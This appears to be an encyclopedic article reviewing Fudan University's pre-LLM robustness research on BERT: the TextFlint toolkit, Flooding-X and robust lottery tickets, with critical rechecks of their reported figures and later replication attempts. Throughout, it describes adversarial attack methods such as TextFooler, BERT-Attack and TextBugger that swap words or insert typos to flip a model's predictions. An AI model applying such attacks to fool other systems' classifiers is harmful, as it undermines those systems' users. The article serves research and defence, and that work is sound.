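# Qi Zhang and the Fudan group on the robustness of language models before LLMs: TextFlint, Flooding-X and robust lottery tickets

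## Measuring robustness: the TextFlint toolkit (2020–2021)

Robustness is how well a language model keeps its accuracy when someone changes its input in ways that should not cause errors. For example, a model that classifies a film review correctly should still do so after someone adds two typos. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied why models that score well on test sets fail such checks. They built TextFlint, a toolkit for measuring these failures, and then developed two defences.

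Qi Zhang co-authored all three papers. Zhang received a doctorate from Fudan in 2009 and has worked in its School of Computer Science since April of that year, according to a biography from the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to Xuanjing Huang's own page, Huang heads the university's language-processing laboratory, and Fudan lists Tao Gui there as a pre-tenured associate professor. Xiao Wang and Qin Liu are joint first authors of the published TextFlint paper. Liu and another co-author, Rui Zheng, later led the papers on the two defences, Flooding-X and robust lottery tickets respectively.

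The model usually tested was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of text to predict missing words. Users then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the resulting model gets right.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, although a human reader would not. Attack programs produce them automatically. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to a prediction and swaps them for near-synonyms until the prediction changes. BERT-Attack (2020) works similarly but uses replacement words that BERT predicts will fit the context. TextBugger (2018) also misspells words, such as by dropping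 or swapping letters. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a model still gets right after such a program has tried to alter them.

The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss (the measure of error) and δ for a perturbation no larger than ε, the training solves:

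min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation. Because a small number can't be added to a word directly, δ is usually added to the vectors that represent the words inside the model.

### The restaurant-review study

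The Fudan work on robustness starts with aspect-based sentiment analysis, the narrow task of identifying the sentiment toward one named thing in a sentence. A review can be positive about the burgers and negative about the fries, for example. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) noted that the usual test sets hardly measure whether a model can make this distinction. (The team included Zhang and Huang, along with two of TextFooler's authors.) In SemEval 2014, a public benchmark, every aspect in the sentence carries the same sentiment in 79.6% of the restaurant examples and 83.9% of the laptop examples, so a model can score well by classifying the overall sentiment and ignoring the aspect.

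To separate the two skills, the team rewrote the test sentences by rule. For example, in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the target is burgers and the right answer is positive. RevTgt ("reverse target") flips the opinion about the target to give "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which makes the right answer negative. RevNon ("reverse non-target") flips the opinion about the fries instead, giving "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and the right answer stays positive. A model that only adds up good and bad words would count one of each in both rewritten sentences, so it could get both right only by luck. Another rule, AddDiff, appends one to three remarks that express the opposite sentiment about other things.

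The program looks for an antonym in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and keeps only candidates with the same part of speech. If none fits, it inserts "not". It then adjusts the conjunction, which is why "and" became "but" in both burger sentences. Two native speakers checked the output and accepted the sentiment labels of 95.24% of the restaurant sentences. Annotators corrected the rest.

The most telling result comes from BERT-Sent, a control model that never receives the aspect. It scored 80.62% on the original restaurant test, against 83.04% for a BERT model that does receive the aspect, so knowing the aspect added little to the score. The gap was wider on the RevTgt sentences, where BERT with the aspect fell from 90.07% to 63.00% and BERT-Sent fell from 89.60% to 44.80%. Xing and colleagues also report drops of up to 69.73 points, but part of these drops comes from a stricter score,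 which counts an example as correct only if the model gets the original and all its rewrites right.

Adding rewritten sentences to the training data raised BERT from 54.82% to 74.82% on that stricter score. But the same three rules produced both the training and the test sentences, so the gain shows that a model can learn these particular rewrites but doesn't show how it would handle others.

### How TextFlint makes and checks its tests

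In their slides, *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, Gui and Zhang present the burger study as the motivation for a general tool. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from one task to twelve. This long paper has 34 authors. A shorter version, *TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), appeared at the ACL conference that August.

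A user supplies a test set, a model and a short configuration file, and the toolkit makes new tests in three ways:

- Transformations rewrite sentences by rule, without consulting the model. Twenty suit almost any task, among them typos, synonyms, and scanning errors such as "l1ke" for "like". Sixty more belong to particular tasks, including RevTgt and RevNon.
- Subpopulations rewrite nothing. They pick out a slice of the existing test set, such as the longest fifth of the texts, in case a good average hides a weak spot.
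- Attacks query the model and search for a change that flips its prediction. TextFlint offers sixteen of them, built on an earlier toolkit called TextAttack.

Scores under transformations and attacks should be read differently, because a transformation does not depend on the model under test, whereas an attack searches for a version of the text that this particular model handles badly. In a sample report on Gui and Zhang's slides, BERT-Attack cuts a score from 91.4 to 24.0, while most of the transformations in the same report lower scores far less.

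Some of the task-specific rules depend on close knowledge of a language. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software often has to split a sentence into words before doing anything else with it. SwapName makes this step harder by choosing a name whose first character can combine with the character before it. For example, it changes 我朝小明挥了挥手 ("I waved at Xiao Ming") to 我朝向明挥了挥手, where the name is now Xiang Ming. The new name begins with 向, which forms an ordinary word, 朝向 ("towards"), with the preceding 朝 ("at"). A program can mistakenly cut the sentence after 朝向 and break the name in half, although the correct division has not moved. The average F1 score of eight segmentation systems fell by 3.16 points, from 91.52 to 88.36. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

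TextFlint's rules sometimes produce unacceptable sentences, so a validator filters these out using a confidence score computed for each generated sentence. The score draws on five measures: how predictable the sentence is to the language model GPT-2, the proportion of words replaced, the number of edits, the similarity of meaning according to a sentence-comparison model, and BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. A report generator charts the results by branch of linguistics. The chart for BERT on a standard name-recognition test showed marked weakness against misspellings and keyboard slips, and Wang and colleagues suggested placing a spelling corrector in front of the model.

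### What the evaluations found

Gui and colleagues ran 95 models and systems on 6,903 transformed datasets, in more than 67,000 evaluations. The table shows some of their results for BERT, with each drop in score given as a share of the starting score.

| Task and measure | Transformation | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment, accuracy | RevTgt: reverse the opinion of the target | 90.44 | 37.17 | 59% |
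| Name recognition, F1 | CrossCategory: swap in a name of another type | 91.42 | 44.42 | 51% |
| Inference, accuracy | NumWord: require reasoning about numbers | 82.97 | 49.16 | 41% |
| Name recognition, F1 | ConcatSent: join several sentences | 91.43 | 89.91 | 2% |
| Reading comprehension, exact match | ModifyPos: move the answer within the passage | 79.95 | 79.81 | 0.2% |

As the last two rows show, joining sentences or moving the answer barely hurts BERT, so it can tolerate some changes to the text. It fails when a rewrite removes a regularity it could rely on in training, and rules made for one task do this more readily than general ones.

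BERT-base's fall to 37.17 on RevTgt may overstate BERT's weakness. The same table of results has a separate row for "BERT+aspect", which fell only from 90.32 to 62.59, almost exactly the score Xing and colleagues had found for BERT with the aspect as input. The label suggests that the plain BERT-base model did not receive the aspect. If so, its score fell to 37.17 mostly because the input did not specify which aspect to judge, and 62.59 is the fairer measure.

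The abstract of the long paper states that BERT's accuracy falls by more than 50% on tasks such as aspect sentiment, name recognition and inference. The printed tables support this for the first two tasks, if the percentage is relative to the starting score, but not for inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On inference, BERT-base loses at most 41% of its accuracy from a single transformation, and 47% when NumWord and a synonym swap are combined (82.97 to 44.26). None of the eight models in the inference tables loses half its accuracy. A larger drop may exist among the 6,903 datasets, but the paper does not report one.

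A second claim fails because its example uses a misplaced figure. Gui and colleagues argue that combining transformations can lower a model's score by more than the sum of the separate losses, and their example is TENER, a name-recognition model. Unfamiliar names (the OOV transformation, for "out of vocabulary") supposedly lowered its score by 20.18 points, spelling errors by 11.03, and both together by 45.56. In the paper's main table for this task, however, TENER falls from 91.35 to 55.67 on unfamiliar names, a loss of 35.68. The combination table lists the same pairs of numbers in a different row order, which puts the result of another model, Pooled-Flair, in TENER's row. The web version of the paper has the same error. With the correct figure, the separate losses add up to 46.71, slightly more than the combined loss, so the example contradicts the claim. The averages for inference also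 contradict it, with separate losses totalling 41.90 points and a combined loss of 37.73. On average, a combination lowers scores more than either change alone, but not by more than the two separate losses added together.

Commercial services were no more robust. The team tested name recognition by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and CrossCategory lowered their average F1 from 70.50 to 34.89. Typos in the names lowered it much less, from 72.01 to 65.11. The starting scores are a poor guide to which service is best. The researchers read 100 errors and found that Google's system often marked names nested inside longer names, which the benchmark's annotators had left unmarked.

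### Repairing models with transformed data

TextFlint can also generate training data aimed at the faults it finds. Gui and colleagues add transformed sentences to the training set and train as usual. They call this adversarial training, though it differs from the min-max procedure above. They tried their method on ten aspect-sentiment models and reported significant improvement on all three kinds of rewrite.

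That holds for BERT with the aspect as input. Its accuracy rose from 64.93 to 72.61 on RevTgt, from 56.70 to 72.50 on RevNon and from 78.39 to 92.21 on AddDiff. The accuracy of plain BERT-base instead fell to 16.76 on RevTgt, and rose to 78.52 on RevNon and 76.26 on AddDiff. These numbers fit a model that gives the same answer to every sentence. If a model always answers "positive" and is right for a share *a* of the examples, its F1 is 2*a*/(1 + *a*) on that label and zero on the other two labels, so its average F1 is 2*a*/(3(1 + *a*)). This formula gives 9.57 for 16.76% accuracy, 29.32 for 78.52% and 28.84 for 76.26%, and all three match the printed F1 scores to the second decimal.

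MemNet's scores follow the same pattern, while MGAN's are consistent with always predicting "negative" instead. MGAN's gain on RevTgt, from 14.99 to 76.26, is the largest in the table, but probably doesn't come from using the sentence's content. The RevNon column contains another error. Its printed average rises from 68.23 to 72.96 after retraining, but the ten retrained scores average 66.18, a small decline. The BERT+aspect row and the 2020 study both indicate that training on transformed data can repair a model, but the evidence that this works in general is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

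### Whether the labels still hold

All these scores depend on the labels remaining correct after the rewrite. TextFlint checked less here than the burger study had. Three native speakers per text, recruited on Amazon's crowdworking site, rated originals and rewrites from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammaticality. Wang and colleagues report small average declines, from 3.847 to 3.792 for plausibility and from 3.947 to 3.825 for grammaticality. They put the largest fall in plausibility at 0.48, although their table shows 0.60 for ConcatSent. Neither version of the paper reports asking the raters whether the label was still correct, and a plausible, grammatical sentence can still have the wrong label.

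The 95% acceptance rate from 2020 gives some support to RevTgt and the related transformations, but CrossCategory has no such support. Gui and colleagues illustrate it by changing "I love NLP" to "I love Shanghai", without saying which label then counts as correct. All ten name-recognition models, old and new, score between 41 and 48 on this test, which may mean that they share a weakness or that the test's labels are wrong. Even the example Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate an attack is debatable. When the premise "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", the model's verdict on the hypothesis that all of the rooms have balconies changes from contradiction to neutral. A careful reader could defend "neutral" for either premise.

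Attack programs are the most likely to change a text's meaning, because they search for any edit that flips the prediction, and changing the meaning is an effective way to do that. Jin and colleagues had presented TextFooler as preserving both the meaning and the label a human would give. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks, combining human ratings of individual substitutions with a probability calculation. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning, and that BERT is much more robust than the literature on attacks implies.

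Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, extended the criticism to toolkits, including TextFlint. In one of their examples, BERT-Attack replaces "love" with "hate" in a favourable review, and this counts as a successful attack. Their annotators judged only 25.5% of the samples valid for a representative context-based attack, 20.0% for a synonym-based one and 31.5% for a typo-based one. They argue that TextFlint's remedy, a similarity threshold, does not solve this because no single cut-off suits every kind of change. It may discard a sentence with two harmless typos, which real users often make, and keep one whose meaning has flipped. When they compared filters with human judgements, similarity, grammar and perplexity (the predictability measure) all tracked validity inconsistently, and simply measuring the amount of change worked better.

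Chen and colleagues therefore score a model at several levels of alteration and give the lightest the most weight. They also report both average and worst cases. With typos in about 5% of the characters, RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, still classified 90.1% of the altered film reviews correctly on average, but it classified only 35.5% of the reviews correctly in every altered version the program tried. Which figure matters more depends on whether the typos come from careless users or from an adversary with time to experiment.

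Their method has limits too. They call the filtering by amount of change approximate, and they leave task-specific rewrites to future work, so their validity figures do not cover RevTgt or CrossCategory. TextFlint's code did not change in response. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed its last update as September 2022, ten months before the critique appeared.

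## Flooding-X: defending BERT by limiting how far the loss falls (2022)

Adversarial training is slow because it searches for a harmful perturbation before each update of the weights. PGD (projected gradient descent), a common version, searches in several small steps, and each step needs its own backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient. With five steps, PGD makes six backward passes where ordinary fine-tuning makes one. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) timed one epoch, a single run through the training data, on SST-2, a set of about 67,000 film-review texts. Fine-tuning BERT took 260 seconds, PGD took 1,305, and InfoBERT, a defence that adds two penalties from information theory to the loss, took 2,174. Flooding, which needs no adversarial examples, took 272.

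The paper has ten authors, eight at Fudan and two at the research institute of Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker. Liu and Zheng contributed equally, and Zhang is listed ninth. According to the abstract, the method is 2 to 15 times faster than standard adversarial training. In their timings on three datasets, Flooding was 3.4 to 5.2 times faster than the three adversarial-training methods and 8 to 18 times faster than InfoBERT.

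### How Flooding works

Flooding comes from Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* A classifier that labels every training example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so ordinary training keeps pushing the loss toward zero. Ishida and colleagues argued that this makes the model overconfident and less accurate on new data. To prevent it, they chose a flood level *b* and replaced the usual loss J with

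J̃ = |J − b| + b

Flooding takes one line of code. Suppose *b* is 0.2. A loss of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and training proceeds as usual. A loss of 0.15 becomes 0.25 and the gradient reverses, so the next step raises the original loss. The loss therefore hovers around 0.2, roughly the loss of a model that gives each correct label a probability of 82%.

Ishida and colleagues expected the model to drift into a flat region as its loss hovered, meaning a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They wanted this to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Liu and colleagues found that Flooding also helped against attacks, and set out to explain why.

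### The argument from flatness

Their explanation starts from what happens near the flood level, where training alternates between steps down and steps up. With θ again for the weights, let ε now be the learning rate (which sets the step size) and g(θ) the gradient of the loss. A step down followed by a step up gives

θ₁ = θ₀ − ε g(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ + ε g(θ₁)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

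θ₂ = θ₀ − ε g(θ₀) + ε g(θ₀ − ε g(θ₀))

If the step is small, the last gradient is approximately g(θ₀) − ε H g(θ₀), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The two ε g(θ₀) terms then cancel. Since the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, what remains is

θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − ε² H g(θ₀) = θ₀ − (ε²/2) ∇‖g(θ₀)‖²

The pair of steps therefore works like one step of gradient descent on the squared length of the gradient, with a learning rate of ε²/2. For example, a model might have a single weight θ, a loss of 2θ², a learning rate of 0.1 and a flood level of 1. At θ = 1 the loss is 2 and the gradient is 4, so the first step lowers the weight to 0.6. The loss there is 0.72, which is below the flood level, so the next step raises the weight to 0.84. The net movement is 0.16, which matches the formula exactly, and the gradient has shrunk from 4 to 3.36.

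Karakida and colleagues proved an exact version of this result in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022). They wrote that earlier researchers had missed the connection, and *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (2023) credits them with it. But Liu and colleagues had published the approximate version five months before Karakida and colleagues.

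The theorem applies only when every training step uses the whole dataset. In Liu and colleagues' equations, training steps down on one batch and up on the next, but the same function g is used for both. If the batches have different gradients, g_A and g_B, the first-order terms do not cancel and leave ε(g_B − g_A). At a typical learning rate for BERT, 0.00002, ε²/2 is only 0.0000000002, so this remainder can easily be much larger than the effect in the derivation. The remainder does not simply average out, because Flooding steps down on batches whose loss is above *b* and up on those below it. This tends to even out the losses across batches, which may be useful but is a different mechanism from the one in the derivation.

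Ordinary training can also produce a small gradient. When Karakida and colleagues trained an image classifier with Flooding, the gradient began to shrink once the loss neared the flood level, as the theory predicts. But ordinary training always ended with a gradient of almost zero, because the loss could barely fall any further. If a small gradient were enough to make a model robust, undefended BERT should be robust too.

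The argument also depends on a link between flatness, which describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and robustness to attacks, which change the input. Liu and colleagues cite four papers for this link but do not prove it. In one of them, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that flatter models were more robust. However, they studied image models, mostly adversarially trained ones, and measured the flatness of the loss on adversarial examples. They wrote that flatness in the clean loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness", and Flooding-X uses only the clean loss.

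Flatness is also hard to measure. Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of one network, which changed a standard measure of its curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the direction of the rescaling, but left its robustness the same. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gave a counterexample to a published method that used one measure of flatness to certify robustness. The certificate was wrong by a factor of more than 210. The counterexample refutes that certificate, but it doesn't show whether flatness and robustness often occur together in practice.

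In their one direct test of inputs, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the vectors representing the words in SST-2, and the loss changed most smoothly for the model trained with Flooding-X. Random noise is a much weaker test than a change chosen to cause an error, so the main evidence for the defence is the attack results.

### Choosing the flood level

Flooding keeps the model from finishing its learning if *b* is too high and does almost nothing if *b* is too low. Liu and colleagues found that, between these extremes, even a slight change in *b* could greatly affect robustness. Ishida and colleagues had searched for a good value by trying many. Flooding-X keeps Flooding but narrows this search by setting *b* near the training loss at which the model is about to overfit, that is, to start learning peculiarities of some training examples at the expense of others.

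To find that moment, Liu and colleagues introduced gradient accordance, which measures whether a training step that helps one batch also helps the others. For two examples with gradients g₁ and g₂, a gradient step on the first with a small learning rate ε changes the loss on the second by about −ε g₁·g₂. The second loss therefore falls if the gradients point in similar directions, making the product positive, and rises if they point in opposing directions.

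Comparing every pair of examples would take too long, so the method groups the examples in each batch by label and computes one gradient per group. It compares two groups by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For two batches *s* and *t* with *k* classes, the score is the average over all pairs of different classes:

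S(s, t) = 1/(k(k − 1)) × Σ over i ≠ j of cos(g_s,i , g_t,j)

On SST-2, for example, this compares the positive reviews in each batch with the negative reviews in the other. The last stage combines the scores of all pairs of batches within part of an epoch. Liu and colleagues track the combined score during training, find the interval where its sign changes, and use the training loss in that interval as the range for *b*.

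The Flooding-X paper is inconsistent about which sign of the score means overfitting. By definition, a negative score means that an update on some batches raises the loss on others, so the method section treats a negative score as the sign of overfitting. According to the discussion of the results, however, overfitting begins when the score turns from negative to positive. The caption of the accompanying graph contains both versions. In it, the model is overfitted when the score is above zero, but the marked intervals are described as changes from positive to negative. If the score crosses zero only once, the crossing gives the same *b* either way, but if it crosses more than once, someone trying to reproduce the method has to guess which crossing to use.

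### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base for 10 epochs on five datasets and attacked the final model with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Besides SST-2, they used IMDB (long film reviews), AG News (news topics), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases). They attacked the full test sets of SST-2 and MRPC, and 800 random examples from each of the others. The table shows accuracy under attack by TextFooler, in per cent.

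| Dataset | Undefended BERT | PGD | Plain Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 42.4 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 27.9 |
| MRPC | 6.4 | 6.9 | 15.9 | 19.9 |

Flooding-X scored highest in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, and never lowered clean accuracy. PGD scored highest in the other three. Its lead was narrow on QNLI under TextFooler, but larger on QNLI under TextBugger (33.8 against 29.5) and on AG News under BERT-Attack (32.8 against 27.4). Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient accordance changed too little on QNLI to show when overfitting began.

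The Flooding-X paper also states that the method improves BERT's accuracy under attack by 100 to 400%. The full results vary more widely, from a 25% gain on SST-2 under TextBugger to almost 650% on QNLI under BERT-Attack, where undefended BERT's accuracy was only 3.5%.

Flooding-X also did better than plain Flooding in all 15 comparisons, by 8.5 points on SST-2 under TextFooler, and this gap is harder to explain. The two methods train the model in the same way and differ only in how they choose *b*. Liu and colleagues searched for plain Flooding's *b* in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result, which should leave little room for improvement. Perhaps the best values lie between those steps, or the search favoured clean accuracy over robustness. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since they report a single figure for each method and no spread across repeated runs.

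The timing comparison also covers only Flooding with *b* already chosen. It excludes the time spent computing gradient accordance, which needs a separate gradient for each class in each batch. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) later found that a defence they label Flooding-X took 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as fine-tuning, against 4.1 to 10.2 times for PGD. They do not say whether their figure includes choosing *b*. Even if that took a few extra training runs, Flooding-X could still be faster than PGD, but it would no longer be as fast as ordinary fine-tuning.

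### Later tests

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the gains on SST-2. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT-base with Flooding alone, using flood levels from Liu and colleagues' paper. Accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 7.00% without Flooding, and 4.93%, 7.49% and 4.13% at flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05. They concluded that Flooding does not improve robustness by itself, which "contradicts" Liu and colleagues' results.

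Flooding-X did slightly better in Wang and Lin's benchmark. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 11.64%, which beat PGD and two other forms of adversarial training but was far below the 34.9% reported in 2022. BERT also gained between 1.5 and 5.2 points on their three other classification datasets. Flooding-X did not reliably help newer models. On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 7.80% to 5.44% and DeBERTa's from 8.57% to 7.36%. Wang and Lin write that Flooding-X "consistently underperforms" the other defences, which is too strong for their BERT results but fair for the rest. Their own defence, which also curbs overconfidence but through temperature scaling, reached 43.27% with BERT on SST-2 and took about the same resources to train.

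Some of the shortfall may come from differences in training. Wang and Lin used a version of SST-2 with 6,920 training sentences, about a tenth of the number in the 2022 study, and they describe fine-tuning for four epochs. Liu and colleagues trained for ten and saw robustness rise most steeply from the seventh epoch onward, when the loss on most batches was falling below the flood level. A four-epoch run may therefore end before Flooding has much effect. Zhu and Rao's result is harder to explain this way, since their training set was the same size as the one in the 2022 study.

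The best independent evidence for Flooding-X comes from Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They tested it against GBDA, an attack that can use the model's gradients, whereas TextFooler uses only its outputs. Flooding-X raised accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 40.0% on IMDB, from 0.4% to 16.3% on AG News and from 16.3% to 47.8% on QNLI. Neither Zhu and Rao nor Wang and Lin tried Flooding alone on these three datasets, so their results do not directly contradict these. The method may work on some tasks and not on others, or its success may depend on details of the set-up, which Yang and colleagues based on the 2022 paper.

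Yang and colleagues also showed that adversarial training could do much better than the versions in the 2022 comparison. Their version finds each perturbation in a single step and uses the time saved to train for 30 epochs. It reached 70.8% on IMDB under TextFooler, against 40.5% for Flooding-X, and beat Flooding-X in every comparison except QNLI under GBDA. But it took as long to train as PGD, so Flooding-X is still faster to train.

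Yang and colleagues copied their Flooding-X scores from the original paper, except those for the GBDA test. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also list Flooding-X as a baseline in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, and take most of their baseline results from the original publications. Such comparisons therefore add little evidence that the 2022 scores can be reproduced.

Flooding is better supported as part of adversarial training. Zhu and Rao found that adversarially trained language models soon memorise the perturbed training examples. Their loss on these examples falls to almost zero, while their loss on perturbed test examples keeps rising. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, did not prevent this. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, stopped the rise only at settings that badly hurt accuracy. Flooding kept the test loss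 low and improved accuracy against PGD perturbations. Zhu and Rao applied the flood level to the loss on adversarial examples, the same loss whose flatness Stutz and colleagues had linked to robustness.

The benefit against real text attacks was less consistent. Under the TextFooler attack on SST-2, adding Flooding raised the accuracy of a model trained with FreeLB from 8.94% to 11.93%, but lowered that of a model trained with TAVAT from 14.56% to 11.24%. On AG News, with DeBERTa in place of BERT, FreeLB gained 0.6 points and TAVAT lost 4.5. Zhu and Rao could not explain why TAVAT did worse and left the question to future work.

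## Robust lottery tickets: defending BERT by removing weights (2022–2024)

Flooding-X changes BERT's training but keeps all of its weights. At the same 2022 conference, the group also presented a defence that removes some of them, in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) argued that some of BERT's weights add nothing to its accuracy and may make it easier to attack, so removing them before fine-tuning should make the model more robust. Zheng and Bao contributed equally, and Zhang is listed eighth of nine authors, three of whom worked at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company.

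### From winning tickets to robust tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the underlying idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). According to the hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone, from those same starting weights, to about the same accuracy as the full network. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they trained the network, removed the weights closest to zero, returned the rest to their starting values and trained again. Repeating this cycle, called iterative magnitude pruning, increases the share of weights removed, or sparsity.

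Fine-tuning BERT starts from its pre-trained weights rather than random ones. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reported winning tickets with 40% to 90% of the weights removed. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky found that even randomly chosen subnetworks could reach similar accuracy after fine-tuning.

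Robustness is harder to preserve. Zheng and colleagues note that two studies from 2021 had found pruned models less resistant to attacks than the originals. One of them, by Du and colleagues, traced this to overfitting on examples that a model can solve by a shortcut. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, an ordinary winning ticket with 20% of its weights removed kept BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB, but its accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 7.2%, against 12.2% for the full model.

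They therefore proposed a robust version of the hypothesis, which holds that a pre-trained model such as BERT contains subnetworks that match the full model's accuracy and resist attacks better when fine-tuned alone from their pre-trained weights. Magnitude pruning is a poor way to find these robust tickets because a weight's size doesn't necessarily indicate whether it helps an attacker.

### How the search works

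The method multiplies every weight in BERT's attention and feed-forward layers by a number called a mask. A mask of 1 keeps the weight and a mask of 0 removes it. The search starts from a fine-tuned BERT and adjusts only the masks.

Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change by small amounts, which rules out a mask that can only be 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues therefore drew each mask from a hard concrete distribution, an existing device for this problem. It starts with a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

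s = σ( [log(u/(1 − u)) + log α] / β )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts α, and a higher α makes a high s more likely. The temperature β controls how strongly the values of s cluster near 0 and 1. The next step stretches s to the range from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

m = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ)) = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

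For example, s = 0.95 stretches to 1.04, which clips to a mask of exactly 1. A value of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.05 stretches to −0.04, which clips to exactly 0. The masks can therefore switch weights fully on or off, while α still varies smoothly and has a gradient.

Without further pressure, the search could simply keep every weight. A penalty R(m) discourages this by averaging, over all the masks, the probability that a mask is not zero:

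R(m) = average over i of σ( log αᵢ − βᵢ log(−γ/ζ) )

If α and β are both 1, for instance, s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The mask is zero only when s is below 1/12, so the weight contributes 11/12 to the average, and the formula gives the same figure. The full objective adds this penalty to the loss from adversarial training:

min over m of { average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y) ] + λR(m) }

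Here m ⊙ θ means each weight multiplied by its mask, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner maximisation is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, but the outer minimisation changes which weights the model uses rather than their values.

After 20 epochs, the method ranks the weights by α and removes the lowest-ranked ones in a single cut. One search can therefore produce tickets of any sparsity, whereas magnitude pruning needs repeated rounds. The paper equates α with the expected value of s, which can't be right because α can exceed 1 and s cannot. This doesn't affect the ranking, since a higher α always means a higher expected s at the same temperature. The method then resets the surviving weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes them as usual for three epochs, without adversarial examples. Only the choice of weights carries over from the adversarial search to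 the finished model, so any extra robustness has to come from that choice.

### What the experiments found

The table shows accuracy (%) under attack by TextFooler, with the subnetworks' sparsity beside each dataset. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation and reuses gradients from several perturbation steps.

| Model | IMDB (20%) | AG News (40%) | SST-2 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
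| Fine-tuned BERT | 12.2 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary ticket | 7.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Random subnetwork | 7.4 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| FreeLB | 27.2 | 24.3 | 14.4 |
| InfoBERT | 32.4 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Robust ticket | 55.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 |

The gain on IMDB is very large. On AG News, the robust ticket beat InfoBERT by only 3.4 points, and each score, based on a sample of 1,000 articles, is uncertain by nearly 3 points either way. Across six datasets, the robust ticket scored highest in 14 of 15 comparisons with the other defences. The exception was SST-2 under TextBugger, where FreeLB led by 0.3 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed on IMDB and AG News but fell from 92.0% to 90.9% on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues suggest this drop may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

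Ablations showed that the mask search and the adversarial loss both matter. On IMDB, the score fell from 55.6% to 15.1% when magnitude pruning replaced the learned masks, and to 5.4% when the masks were learned without the adversarial loss. Pruning alone is no defence. The random subnetwork's clean accuracy on IMDB was 93.1%, only a point below BERT's, but TextFooler's attacks succeeded against it more often than against BERT.

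Two choices in the experiments favour the robust tickets. Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90% and reported the one with the best robustness, but didn't describe using separate data to choose it. They then used the same sparsity for the ordinary tickets instead of choosing the best one for them too. These choices could explain a small lead but are unlikely to explain one of 23 points.

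They also state that every result is the average of five runs. But all 18 scores under attack in the main IMDB results are multiples of 0.2. A single run on the 500 sampled reviews can only give multiples of 0.2, while about two in five averages over five runs should end in an odd tenth. The printed scores may therefore come from single runs, in which case they do not show how much the result depends on the random seed.

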